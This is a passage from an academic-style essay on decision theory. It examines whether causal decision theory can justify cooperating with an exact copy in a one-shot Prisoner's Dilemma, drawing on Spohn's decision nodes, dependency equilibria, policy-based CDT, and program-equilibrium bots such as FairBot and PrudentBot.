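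### Whether it's still causal decision theory

Some people think CDT already recommends cooperation if we give it a good enough causal graph. They point out that solving a decision problem takes two steps, turning the problem's description into a graph and then calculating which option is best. CDT's formula covers only the second step, so a bad answer may come from a bad graph.

They apply this to Newcomb's problem as follows. The agent's algorithm determines both what she chooses and what the predictor expects:

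Prediction ← Algorithm → Choice

The problem stipulates that her algorithm has already fixed what she'll do by the time she reaches Choice, so she has only one option there. Putting her decision at Choice would wrongly treat it as free to vary after the prediction. We should put it at Algorithm instead, where she still has several options, and CDT's ordinary rule then recommends taking one box. Doing the same in the twin game gives the graph in which one variable sets both programs, and CDT cooperates.

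Opponents reply that this changes the question. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses which boxes to take, not which algorithm to have, and she does so by running the algorithm she already has. Running it isn't pointless, even though its output was already determined, because she doesn't know the output until she runs it. An agent who decides about boxes by pretending to choose an algorithm is doing roughly what TDT recommends, even if she calls it CDT with a better graph.

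I expect a causal theorist to side with the opponents here, as the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry on CDT does. The entry describes classic CDT as a theory in which the agent supposes a different physical act while holding fixed the rest of the universe, its past and the facts of mathematics. The output of a fixed function on a given input is a fact of mathematics, so on this definition a causal agent must hold it fixed too.

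One reader of *Decision Theories* thought the dispute was mostly about words. In this reader's view, academic philosophers have reserved the name "CDT" for a theory that uses incorrect graphs, and CDT and TDT are the same theory if we define causality in the "technical Markovian way". A graph is Markovian if each variable, once we know its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. The twin game's graph isn't Markovian without a node for the function's output, because the two acts remain correlated even when we know everything about the copying.

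The Markov condition does give a causal theorist a reason to add the missing node. But an agent can accept that node and still intervene only on her own act, like Bob, the causal theorist watching people face Newcomb's problem. The reader's claim is therefore too strong, unless the definition of CDT also requires her to intervene on the node.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, calls FDT "structurally similar" to CDT, but says that FDT also treats logical dependencies as relevant to a decision. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Gary Drescher restates TDT so that a particular physical agent chooses a particular physical act, just as in CDT. The agent then counts everything downstream of the same computation, wherever it runs, as following from the act. Drescher thinks this is TDT in different words. If he is right, we can't tell whether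 an agent follows CDT just by checking whether she chooses an act or a program. We also need to know what kind of dependence the arrows in her graph represent.

By that test, an agent who sets one program for both rooms follows CDT if the arrow to her twin's act represents physical causation, as it does for the technician at the console. She is not following CDT if the arrow represents only the fact that both machines compute the same function. What CDT recommends also depends on what the agent believes about causation. Someone who thought that a perfect predictor receives information from the future could take one box in Newcomb's problem and still follow CDT, because she would think that her choice causes the prediction. Similarly, an agent who believed that her choice physically reprogrammed the other machine could follow CDT and cooperate with her twin. But in the twin game that belief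 would be false, so she would be cooperating because her beliefs about the physical world were less accurate than the defector's.

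## Could the agent choose an intention or a disposition instead?

A physical act has causes inside the agent. Before she presses a button, she forms an intention to press it, and she may have had a disposition to press it long before that. Under CDT, she imagines setting the act, but several philosophers have proposed that she imagine setting one of these earlier causes instead. Unlike the output of a function, an intention or a disposition exists at a particular place and time, so it can have physical effects besides the act, and sometimes those effects matter more than the act does.

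### Spohn's decision node

Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows how this can happen. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you can foresee this tonight, so it seems you can't form the intention.

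Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a follower of CDT can win the $10,000, and can also take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but the usual complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality came to sound "self-pitying" to him. His solution is to add a node for the agent's *decision situation*, meaning her beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. In the toxin puzzle, this node causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. In Newcomb's problem, he suggests, it causes both the prediction and the choice of boxes:

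```
   Standard graph                  Spohn's graph

Decision
                                     /        \
                                    v          v
 Boxes      Prediction           Boxes      Prediction
      \      /                        \      /
       v    v                          v    v
      Winnings                        Winnings
```

On the standard graph, the agent sets Boxes, which doesn't affect the prediction, so she takes both. On Spohn's graph, she sets Decision, which does affect it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, deciding to take one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, and deciding to take both has an expected payoff of $11,000. Every arrow on Spohn's graph is an ordinary causal one, provided the decision comes before the prediction.

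Adding a decision node isn't enough to get this result. Ellery Eells had already added one, but he drew the prediction and the decision as effects of some unknown earlier factor, X:

Prediction ← X → Decision → Boxes

An agent who knows what decision situation she is in learns nothing more about X from her act, so on this graph she should take both boxes. Spohn compares this to the smoking lesion. His own graph corresponds to a different story, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. It would then be better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

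Spohn also explains how his graph relates to one without a decision node. If we delete a common cause from a graph, its effects are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. Normally Spohn draws that arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, which here is from Prediction to Boxes. But an agent who sets Boxes cuts every arrow into it, so the correlation would disappear from her calculation. He therefore stipulates that when we delete a decision, the new arrows run from the act to the decision's other effects, even those that happened earlier. The arrow from Boxes to Prediction means only that both come from the same decision, not that the act causes the earlier prediction.

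His justification is that it shouldn't matter whether a side effect of the decision happens before or after the act. A causal theorist who cares only about what the act causes can reject this, because the act doesn't cause the decision's side effects, whenever they happen. So the argument depends on treating the decision, rather than the act, as what the agent chooses.

In the usual story, however, the agent first hears about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, long after the prediction. Spohn replies that she may start deliberating then and discover that, just by being rational, she was committed to taking one box all along. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people held before they considered the question. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

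### Two copies have two decisions

In the twin game, each player makes a decision in its own brain or its own memory:

Agent's act ← Agent's decision ← Copying → Twin's decision → Twin's act

This has the same shape as Eells's graph, not Spohn's, because the agent's decision doesn't cause anything in the other room. When she imagines setting her decision, she cuts the arrow to it from Copying and leaves her twin's decision unchanged. Deciding to defect is therefore worth $1,000 more than deciding to cooperate, just as when each player could install only its own program.

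A single decision can affect both players only if she makes it before she is copied. Suppose a machine copies her on Tuesday and the game takes place on Wednesday. If she firmly resolved on Monday to cooperate, both players would inherit that resolution. But if she first hears of the game on Wednesday, nothing she decides then can affect her twin. She would have to say, as Spohn does about the boxes, that she was already committed before Tuesday without knowing it. This might be true, but her thinking on Wednesday would only reveal the commitment. If she treats it as still open to choice, she is choosing part of the past, which CDT requires her to hold fixed.

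Spohn's own model of the Prisoner's Dilemma takes a different route. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, joins the two players' decisions with a double arrow:

Agent's act ← Agent's decision ↔ Twin's decision → Twin's act

He agrees that a causal loop would be impossible, so he treats each decision as lasting long enough for influence to flow back and forth. The acts still don't influence each other. He concedes that if we instead modeled the prisoners as sitting in separate cells with no communication, we would have to delete the double arrow, and both would defect. He claims only that we don't have to model them this way.

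The rules of the twin game exclude communication, so we have to assume that neither player's decision causally influences the other's. Spohn asks why people shouldn't be entangled if photons can be, but this comparison doesn't supply a physical route from one decision to the other. His model therefore recommends cooperation only if we allow an influence that the game rules out, or let the double arrow stand for something other than physical causation. If it stands for the fact that both players compute the same function, the model recommends cooperation for the same reason that TDT does.

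Some readers have noticed that Spohn's decision nodes resemble TDT's logical nodes, since both come before the act and the prediction. They disagree about whether this makes Spohn's theory an extension of CDT or just ordinary CDT with the right graph. The resemblance is close in Newcomb's problem, where a single decision precedes both the act and the prediction, but the two kinds of node differ in the twin game because there are two decisions and only one function.

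One informal proposal for extending CDT tries to close this gap by defining two agents as "entangled" over a pair of decisions if, for any beliefs they might share, both would give the same answer to each. Exact copies meet this condition. But the condition doesn't require either agent to physically influence the other, so an agent who uses it to link her choice to her twin's is relying on logical dependence.

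Another reader asked why anyone would start by treating the copies' decisions as separate. Suppose several copies of a learning program each control a robotic arm, and each sees all the arms move in unison. Each copy would learn that it controls all of them, and would need extra information to think otherwise. This is a good point about what an agent could learn from observation alone, but the agent in the twin game has the extra information, because she knows there are two unconnected machines.

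### Dependency equilibria

We can also ask what the players would have to believe for cooperation to be stable, leaving aside what might make those beliefs true. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does best given fixed expectations about the other. Game theorists usually justify this by inferring from the players' causal independence that neither should treat her own choice as evidence about the other's, as Spohn and Radzvilas explain in *Dependency Equilibria*. Spohn (2007) drops that inference in an earlier paper with the same main title.

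A *dependency equilibrium* assigns a joint probability to every pair of acts. It requires that any act a with positive probability satisfy the following condition, for every alternative a′ open to the same player:

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

Each sum runs over the other player's possible acts, b. The condition uses the same conditional probabilities as EDT, and it must hold for both players at once.

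If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability of anything given that one of them defects is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every pair of acts positive probability and approach certainty of mutual cooperation. In the twin game, we could give mutual defection a small probability ε, each mismatched pair ε², and mutual cooperation the rest. As ε approaches zero, the value of cooperating approaches $1,000,000 and the value of defecting approaches $1,000. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

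But mutual defection is also an equilibrium under this definition. If each player independently cooperates with probability ε, defecting is $1,000 better however small ε is. The definition requires only one suitable series, and letting ε shrink to zero provides one. An agent who is certain that her twin will match whichever act she chooses can rule this series out, but then her reason to cooperate comes from that belief, not from the definition of equilibrium.

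There are also equilibria in between. Spohn uses a game where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In one family of equilibria, each player cooperates with probability x. The chance that the other cooperates is (1 + x)/2 if she cooperates and x/2 if she defects. Then:

Value of cooperating = 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x

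Value of defecting = 3 × x/2 + 1 × (1 − x/2) = 1 + x

Neither act is better than the other, so every x between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium. Spohn favours the one in which both players are certain to cooperate, because each then gets 2 and no other dependency equilibrium gives either player more.

Spohn thinks the symmetry argument for cooperation reaches the right conclusion too quickly, because mutual defection is symmetrical too. His own definition also allows mutual defection, so he picks the equilibrium that is best for both players. In the 2003 paper he says he doesn't need to show that cooperation is the *only* rational choice in a one-shot game. His larger aim is to refute the argument that rational players must defect in every round of a repeated game of known length. The first step of that argument is that they must defect in the last round, so it fails if cooperation could be rational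 there.

The 2007 paper describes the players' decisions as jointly caused, but says that the players are "free to break the entanglement" and defect. A causal agent would want to break it, since she gains $1,000 if her twin still cooperates, but an exact copy can't break it alone.

### Whether a decision is an intervention

Another way to stay with physical causes is to ask whether the agent's choice is an intervention. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that the dispute between CDT and EDT depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. According to Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, they think both sides can follow a single rule, maximising conditional expected utility. This rule gives CDT's advice to an agent who represents herself as intervening and EDT's advice to one who doesn't,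 so the two sides disagree about how choices come about rather than about what rationality requires.

An intervention needs an independent cause. For example, Schwarz describes an experiment that pays people to take something, whether or not they care about their health. It is hard to see what could play the payment's role in the twin game, where the program and its input fully determine what the agent does. If an intervention has to be a real event with an independent cause, an exact copy never intervenes, and under the single rule she should cooperate.

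This would be a neat solution, but it has a drawback in the smoking lesion case. The lesion influences whether people smoke, so a smoker who hasn't already noticed the urge isn't intervening either, and under the rule she should refrain. Causal theorists can also repeat that the intervention is only a way of measuring what the act causes, not a real event.

An agent might be unsure whether she is intervening. Let i be her credence that she is, and suppose it doesn't depend on which act she chooses. If she is intervening, defecting is $1,000 better, and if she isn't, cooperating is $999,000 better. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities, cooperating is ahead by

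(1 − i) × $999,000 − i × $1,000 = $999,000 − $1,000,000i

She should therefore cooperate unless she is more than 99.9% sure that she is intervening.

### Dispositions and policies

Gauthier and Fisher have proposed evaluating an agent's dispositions first and then her acts. A cooperative disposition can benefit her when other people detect it and treat her better for it. In the twin game, however, her twin observes nothing about her before he chooses, so a cooperative disposition does better only if changing hers also changes his. As with decisions, the only physical cause that could change both came before the copying.

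A theory can simply accept this and have the agent set the earlier cause. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a policy-based version of CDT that does so. The agent chooses her policy by its causal effects, and the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements her decision procedure. For a computer program this might be a file of source code, or even pseudocode on a napkin. The advice for the twin game then depends on how the two players came to be alike:

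| History | What the agent sets | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it | The writing on the whiteboard | Cooperates |
| A professor asks two students to use their favourite decision theory, and they independently choose the same algorithm | One student's design | Defects |

Barnett assumes that the students make no mistakes, so the players run the same algorithm in both histories. Under FDT, they should cooperate in both. Barnett treats the histories differently because students who choose for themselves could have chosen different algorithms.

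If someone copied both players from one original program, as in the twin game, Barnett's agent sets the original and cooperates. She does this without appealing to logical dependence, because the original physically caused both players. But nothing she does in the room affects the original program, just as a machine can't change what the professor wrote before the students built it. Barnett asks what a different policy would have caused instead of what the agent's present choice will cause.

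Once the agent can set something in the past, the theory needs a rule for how far back she can go. In a deterministic universe, the initial state also settles her policy. Barnett denies that she can choose that state, because it doesn't *implement* her decision procedure, although it leads to something that does. The smoking lesion is a harder case. If the lesion counted as part of her policy, she would imagine choosing whether to have it, and would give up smoking for no good reason. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

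### Good dispositions that require bad acts

Causal theorists say that the best program to install may sometimes tell an agent to do something irrational, and the same objection applies to intentions and dispositions. In the toxin puzzle, for example, someone who has already won the $10,000 by noon only makes herself ill by drinking the toxin.

Spohn's 2003 paper presents this objection as a dialogue. The critic says that the person can decide again at noon and would be better off, and the defender answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." On Spohn's view, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who planned to think again at noon would never have had the intention the scanner detects. The critic suggests that the person needs an outside device to hold her to her decision, such as telling a friend to return the money if she doesn't drink. The defender replies that a rational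 person doesn't need to guard against her own rationality, only against weakness.

Barnett gives a similar reply about Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert. A driver will take her home if he believes her promise to reward him, and she can't lie convincingly. If she follows either CDT or EDT, she will keep the money once she is home. The driver can foresee this, so he leaves her in the desert. Barnett's agent chooses the policy of paying and doesn't update on having reached home. The driver can foresee that she will pay, so he rescues her. Barnett argues that making the promise and keeping it makes her life go as well as it can.

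A critic can accept that the policy is best and still say that the payment is a mistake, since by then the agent is safe whether or not she pays. Barnett accepts that paying looks like a mistake to an agent who holds the past fixed, but denies that she should hold it fixed. The same refusal to update leads Barnett's agent to pay in counterfactual mugging even when she knows that she has lost the coin toss. Barnett accepts this too, but finds no compelling argument for paying in that case.

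The objection is harder to answer in the twin game because nobody examines the agent. In the toxin puzzle and the desert case, an agent who would go back on her intention loses out because a scanner or a driver detects this. Spohn's defender calls this the hardest question, and concedes that a player who breaks a commitment to cooperate seems to harm only the other player. He can only ask why there shouldn't be joint commitments that neither player could rationally break.

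The defender could add that if the agent broke the commitment, an exact copy would break it too. This repeats the symmetry argument, which causal theorists reject because neither player's act causes the other's.

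## When does ordinary causal reasoning already favour cooperation?

In some games against copies, CDT recommends cooperation without a new choice variable or a joint commitment. This can happen when the agent can rewrite her own program before anyone copies it, when the other player's machine reads her program before it acts, or when she doesn't know which of several instances she is. In each case her choice may have physical effects that the twin game rules out.

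### Rewriting before the copy

Suppose a scientist copies an agent's program on Monday, the agent can rewrite her program on Tuesday, and the scientist copies it again on Wednesday. On Thursday she plays one Prisoner's Dilemma against the Monday copy and one against the Wednesday copy. Before each game, both players hear the same announcement of which game it is.

On Tuesday she still follows CDT, so she asks what each possible rule would cause. Whatever she writes for the game against the Wednesday copy will end up in both players, because the scientist will copy it. The Monday copy is already out of reach. If p is her credence that it will cooperate, her expected winnings are:

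| Rule she writes on Tuesday | Against the Monday copy | Against the Wednesday copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with both | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate with the Wednesday copy only | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate with the Monday copy only | $1,000,000p | $1,000 |
| Defect against both | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second rule is best at every p, so she cooperates with the Wednesday copy and defects against the Monday copy. If the Monday copy also had a chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday, it will have reasoned the same way and will defect against her. She then wins $1,001,000 from the two games, whereas she would have won $2,000,000 if both had written the first rule.

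She has to replace her decision rule on Tuesday, not just plan to cooperate. If she were still a causal agent on Thursday, she would notice that her act could no longer affect the Wednesday copy, and she would defect.

The rewrite leads to mutual cooperation only because both players receive the same input. Suppose the program could tell whether it was running in the original machine or the copy. A causal agent who cared only about the original's winnings would then write a rule that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy. The original would win $1,001,000 and the copy nothing.

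Whether the rewritten agent cooperates with another player depends on whether the rewrite, as a physical event, affects what that player does. Acting after the rewrite isn't enough. If someone stored the Monday copy and first ran it on Friday, it would act after the rewrite but be unaffected by it. One commenter noticed that, oddly, the agent would treat two predictors differently even if they made the same prediction about her, one by watching her rewrite herself and the other by studying a snapshot taken just before.

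Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, "retro-blackmail", in which a causal agent is permanently vulnerable. A researcher decides whether to blackmail a system by reading its *original* source code and predicting whether it would pay. The system would never rewrite itself to refuse, even before the researcher read the code, because rewriting itself would not change the original code. Soares and Fallenstein would like to build an agent that reasons that if it rewrites itself, the instance the researcher is reasoning about will do so too, and the researcher will foresee this and not blackmail it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the prediction comes from the agent's DNA at birth, no decision she makes during her life can cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT advises her to take both boxes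 however early she decides.

### What a causal agent turns into

Yudkowsky claims that a causal agent who can modify herself will choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems". His main example is an agent who can make an irrevocable resolution before Newcomb's predictor examines her. Resolving to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in it, so every decision theory recommends the resolution. An agent deciding whether to chew gum has no such reason to resolve against it, because no resolution will change her genes.

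He also uses the example to argue that CDT is inconsistent over time. An agent who resolves in advance to take one box gets the same million as one who decides on the spot, yet CDT recommends the first decision and rules out the second. Likewise, in the twin game, two cooperating copies win $1,000,000 each, whether they inherited a resolution to cooperate or decided in the room.

Yudkowsky considers a causal theorist's answer that an agent who resolves early is unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change when he heard the Sirens. The causal agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and she resolves early only to influence the predictor. On this view, her early decision causes her to get the million, while a late decision is only correlated with getting it. Yudkowsky replies that this difference shouldn't matter if the agent gets the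 same outcome either way. He acknowledges that he has not yet shown that outcomes are the right test, and a causal theorist has no reason to grant that they are.

Even if Yudkowsky's claim about self-modification is right, the agent doesn't become a timeless agent in general. He later said in an online discussion that CDT turns into "a weirder system", which he called Son-of-CDT. This successor, like the agent he had imagined revising itself at 7am, takes account of links between computations only when they run through the physical consequences of the decision to build it.

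Yudkowsky thinks other agents could exploit a causal agent's successor as easily as they could exploit the causal agent herself. He uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An agent following a theory like FDT could predictably refuse anything below $9.99. A causal agent would offer $9.99, since a cent is better than nothing. She could try to build a successor that insists on a fairer split. But she expects the other agent to refuse less than $9.99 from her successors too, and she sees no physical way for her choice of successor to change that, so she doesn't build one.

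Others in the discussion disagreed. One argued that Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, because what a causal agent builds depends on which opponents she expects it to meet. Another pointed out that the exploiter would need to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide. These are good reasons to doubt that the successor would always lose at bargaining, but they don't give it a reason to cooperate with the Monday copy.

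Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly that they would expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that agents change how they make decisions as soon as possible. They credit CDT with revealing its own flaws, but don't think such a theory is a strong candidate for the standard of rational choice. Causal theorists can answer, as they do about programmers, that a program worth installing may still recommend irrational acts.

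### A program that is a best reply to itself

CDT can also recommend submitting a cooperative program if the other player's machine will read it. One example is the clique program, which cooperates only with programs identical to itself. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts, so neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

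Two clique programs form such an equilibrium. Call the clique program M. To show that M is a best reply to itself, suppose the other player has submitted M and consider everything the agent could submit:

1. If she submits M, each program finds that the other is identical, so both cooperate and she wins $1,000,000.
2. If she submits anything else, M finds a difference and defects. She wins $1,000 if her program defects and nothing if it cooperates.

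The most she can win by submitting a different program is $1,000, so M is a best reply to M. The proof works in any Prisoner's Dilemma because it assumes only that mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, and that mutual defection pays more than cooperating alone.

M can be written as a *quine*, a program that reconstructs its own source code, so it doesn't need to store a complete copy of itself to compare with the other program. It stores a template of its code with one gap in it, and fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. This produces M's full text, which M can then compare with the text it received.

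*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard and McAfee each found this program in the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. He also proved a "folk theorem" that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by choosing their acts independently, as long as each gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself against opponents trying to minimise her payoff. In the game used here, that minimum is $1,000, so the theorem covers mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation.

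### Replacing identity with proof

The clique program is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one copy, or translates it from Python into C++, the two versions defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead simulate its opponent and respond to what it does, but if both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

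Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

FairBot cooperates with itself because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Without the theorem, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either predicted at first that the proof searches would fail or gave an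 invalid argument for cooperation.

Suppose two programmers write their own versions of FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second version cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
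4. Anyone can check the first three steps by reading the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B". Each version finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The result depends on the program needing a proof to cooperate. By the same reasoning, a program that defected if and only if it found a proof that its opponent defects would defect against itself.

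FairBot is also a best reply to itself. It never cooperates with a program that defects, so no opponent can win $1,001,000 against it. The most an opponent can win is $1,000,000, which is what FairBot wins against itself. Unlike the clique program, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even some that use different axioms.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could gain another $1,000 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to prove that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector. FairBot does so only when its search for a proof of cooperation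 fails, and showing that the search must fail requires ruling out proofs of false statements.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Identical program | Same rule, different code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clique program** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

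Whether a causal agent should submit FairBot or a program that always defects depends on which opponents she expects. FairBot earns $999,000 more than the defecting program against another FairBot, $1,000 less against an unconditional cooperator, and the same against an unconditional defector. If these are the only possible opponents, she should submit FairBot as long as she thinks another FairBot is at least 1/999 as likely as an unconditional cooperator. But no program is best against every opponent, because someone could always write one that punishes any particular feature of her code.

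Barasz and colleagues' versions search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch limits FairBot to k characters per proof and shows that it still cooperates with itself when k is large enough. He extends this to pairs of quite different programs, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Barasz and colleagues caution that their results don't show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Real agents rarely exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the searches might take impossibly long.

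### Replacing proof with simulation

It may be impossible in practice to prove what a hard-to-interpret program, such as a large neural network, will do. The language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) play by submitting Python code, which is easier to read than the models themselves. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that simulate their opponents instead of proving things about them.

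The starting point is a program that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates regardless of what its opponent does. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated choice. When two of these programs meet, the simulated program may start another simulation, but each level has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1%, each real run sets off an average of 99 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

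With the payoffs used here, we can check that this is an equilibrium. Let q be the probability that an opponent cooperates when it receives this program's code. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected winnings are

$1,000,000 × (ε + (1 − ε)q) + $1,000 × (1 − q)

As long as ε is below 0.999, the opponent's average winnings rise with q, so it does best by always cooperating. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects wins $11,000 on average, and one that always cooperates wins $1,000,000. The argument assumes that the opponent can't tell whether it is in the real game or a simulation.

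Oesterheld's program has trouble with three or more players, because when every program simulates two others, new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random time step and simulate all the players at earlier steps. A program at the first step acts without simulating anyone, so the process ends. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which each can punish defections at earlier steps.

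Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs share a source of random numbers, this approach supports a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. Without that shared source, some cooperative outcomes can't be achieved. In one of their examples, three pirates can split their plunder and get 10 gold pieces each, or a single pirate can run off with 14. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. If one pirate defects three-quarters of the time and there are no shared random numbers, the other two detect this independently, so both hire lawyers at most nine-sixteenths of the time. The defector then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. The other two could punish him by defecting themselves, but he would still average about 10.66.

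The twin game doesn't have this problem. Each player's winnings are the sum of an amount set by her own act and an amount set by her twin's. Cooper and colleagues show that in games of this kind, programs without shared random numbers can reach any outcome that is possible when players act independently and that gives each player strictly more than her guaranteed minimum. Mutual cooperation, at $1,000,000 each, is such an outcome.

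### FairBot at the moment of output

These results explain why a causal agent might *submit* a cooperative program. Critch argues that the program's own decision to cooperate still challenges CDT.

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. The first decides to cooperate after proving that the second will, but before the second prints anything, so what the second prints can't affect the first. From a purely causal point of view, the second should print "defect" and win $1,001,000. He thinks this reasoning is misplaced, because no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. If the second program were one that printed "defect", the first would have found no proof that it cooperates.

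The second FairBot benefits from being cooperative because the first machine reads its code, but that reading is finished before the second FairBot prints anything. CDT can therefore count the benefit when a player decides which program to submit, but not when the program decides what to print. When deciding what to print, the FairBots are in the same position as the two players in the twin game, and a causal theorist can defend defection in the same way.

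### Not knowing which instance one is

A predictor might work by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulated agent mustn't be able to tell that she is simulated, or she might choose differently from the real one. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may therefore be unsure whether she is the real agent or the simulation.

Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that both instances care only about how much the *real* agent wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. One box is therefore ahead by

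s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000 = $1,001,000s − $1,000

CDT recommends taking one box if s is above about 0.001. At s = 0.5, the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both. This doesn't require backwards causation, because each instance influences either the prediction or the real choice, but not both.

In the twin game, the same uncertainty makes no difference to an agent who cares only about her own winnings. Suppose the players are numbered 1 and 2, and she doesn't know which she is. If she is player 1, defecting gains her $1,000, and if she is player 2, defecting gains her $1,000. So defecting is $1,000 better whatever credence she gives to each possibility. Her uncertainty matters only if both players care about the winnings of one particular player, say player 1:

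| What she cares about | What she believes about her identity | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Her own winnings | Equally likely to be either player | −$1,000 |
| Her own winnings | Certain that she is player 1 | −$1,000 |
| Player 1's winnings | Equally likely to be either player | +$499,500 |
| Player 1's winnings | Certain that she is player 1 | −$1,000 |
| Player 1's winnings | Certain that she is player 2 | +$1,000,000 |

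In the third row, CDT recommends cooperation for the same reason it recommends taking one box in the simulation case. But the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because player 2 no longer cares about the $1,000 it could take for itself.

Uncertainty about which player she will be can lead a selfish agent to cooperate if she chooses *before* the copying and expects to be equally likely to wake up as the original or the copy. Suppose the two rooms are labelled and she can write a different rule for each. Defecting in the original's room and cooperating in the copy's would pay $1,001,000 to one player and nothing to the other, an average of $500,500. Cooperating in both rooms would guarantee her $1,000,000, so she would choose that. But after the copying, she controls only her own choice, even if she doesn't know whether she is the original or the copy.

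Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about one's identity can't rescue CDT. He imagines a simulated agent who knows the predictor will shut her down once she chooses. If she cares only about herself, she gains nothing by filling a box for somebody else. If a selfish agent thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real, and that the box has a 1% chance of being full if she is real, she values taking one box at $5,000 and taking both at $5,500. To anyone who objects that the simulated agent ought to care about the real one, Carlsmith replies that they are criticising her values, not her decision to take both boxes.

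Carlsmith also changes the twin game so that the players know who they are. In one version, one player wears a blue hat and the other a red one. In another, the copy's makers have altered its values so that it wants to make paperclips, while the original wants to build utopias. He thinks an agent should still cooperate if the two choices remain closely enough correlated and mutual cooperation is valuable enough. CDT recommends that the agent defect, and she has no uncertainty about her identity that could change that recommendation.

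Some predictors don't need simulations and might instead rely on the agent's genes or on how similar people have behaved. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers whether an agent should identify even with this kind of prediction, on the grounds that anything she believes will act exactly as she does should count as an exact copy of her. Identifying with the prediction might give a causal agent a reason to take one box if she cares about the real agent's winnings. It wouldn't give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate in the twin game, where the other player is already an exact copy.

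## What does it mean to suppose that a function had a different output?

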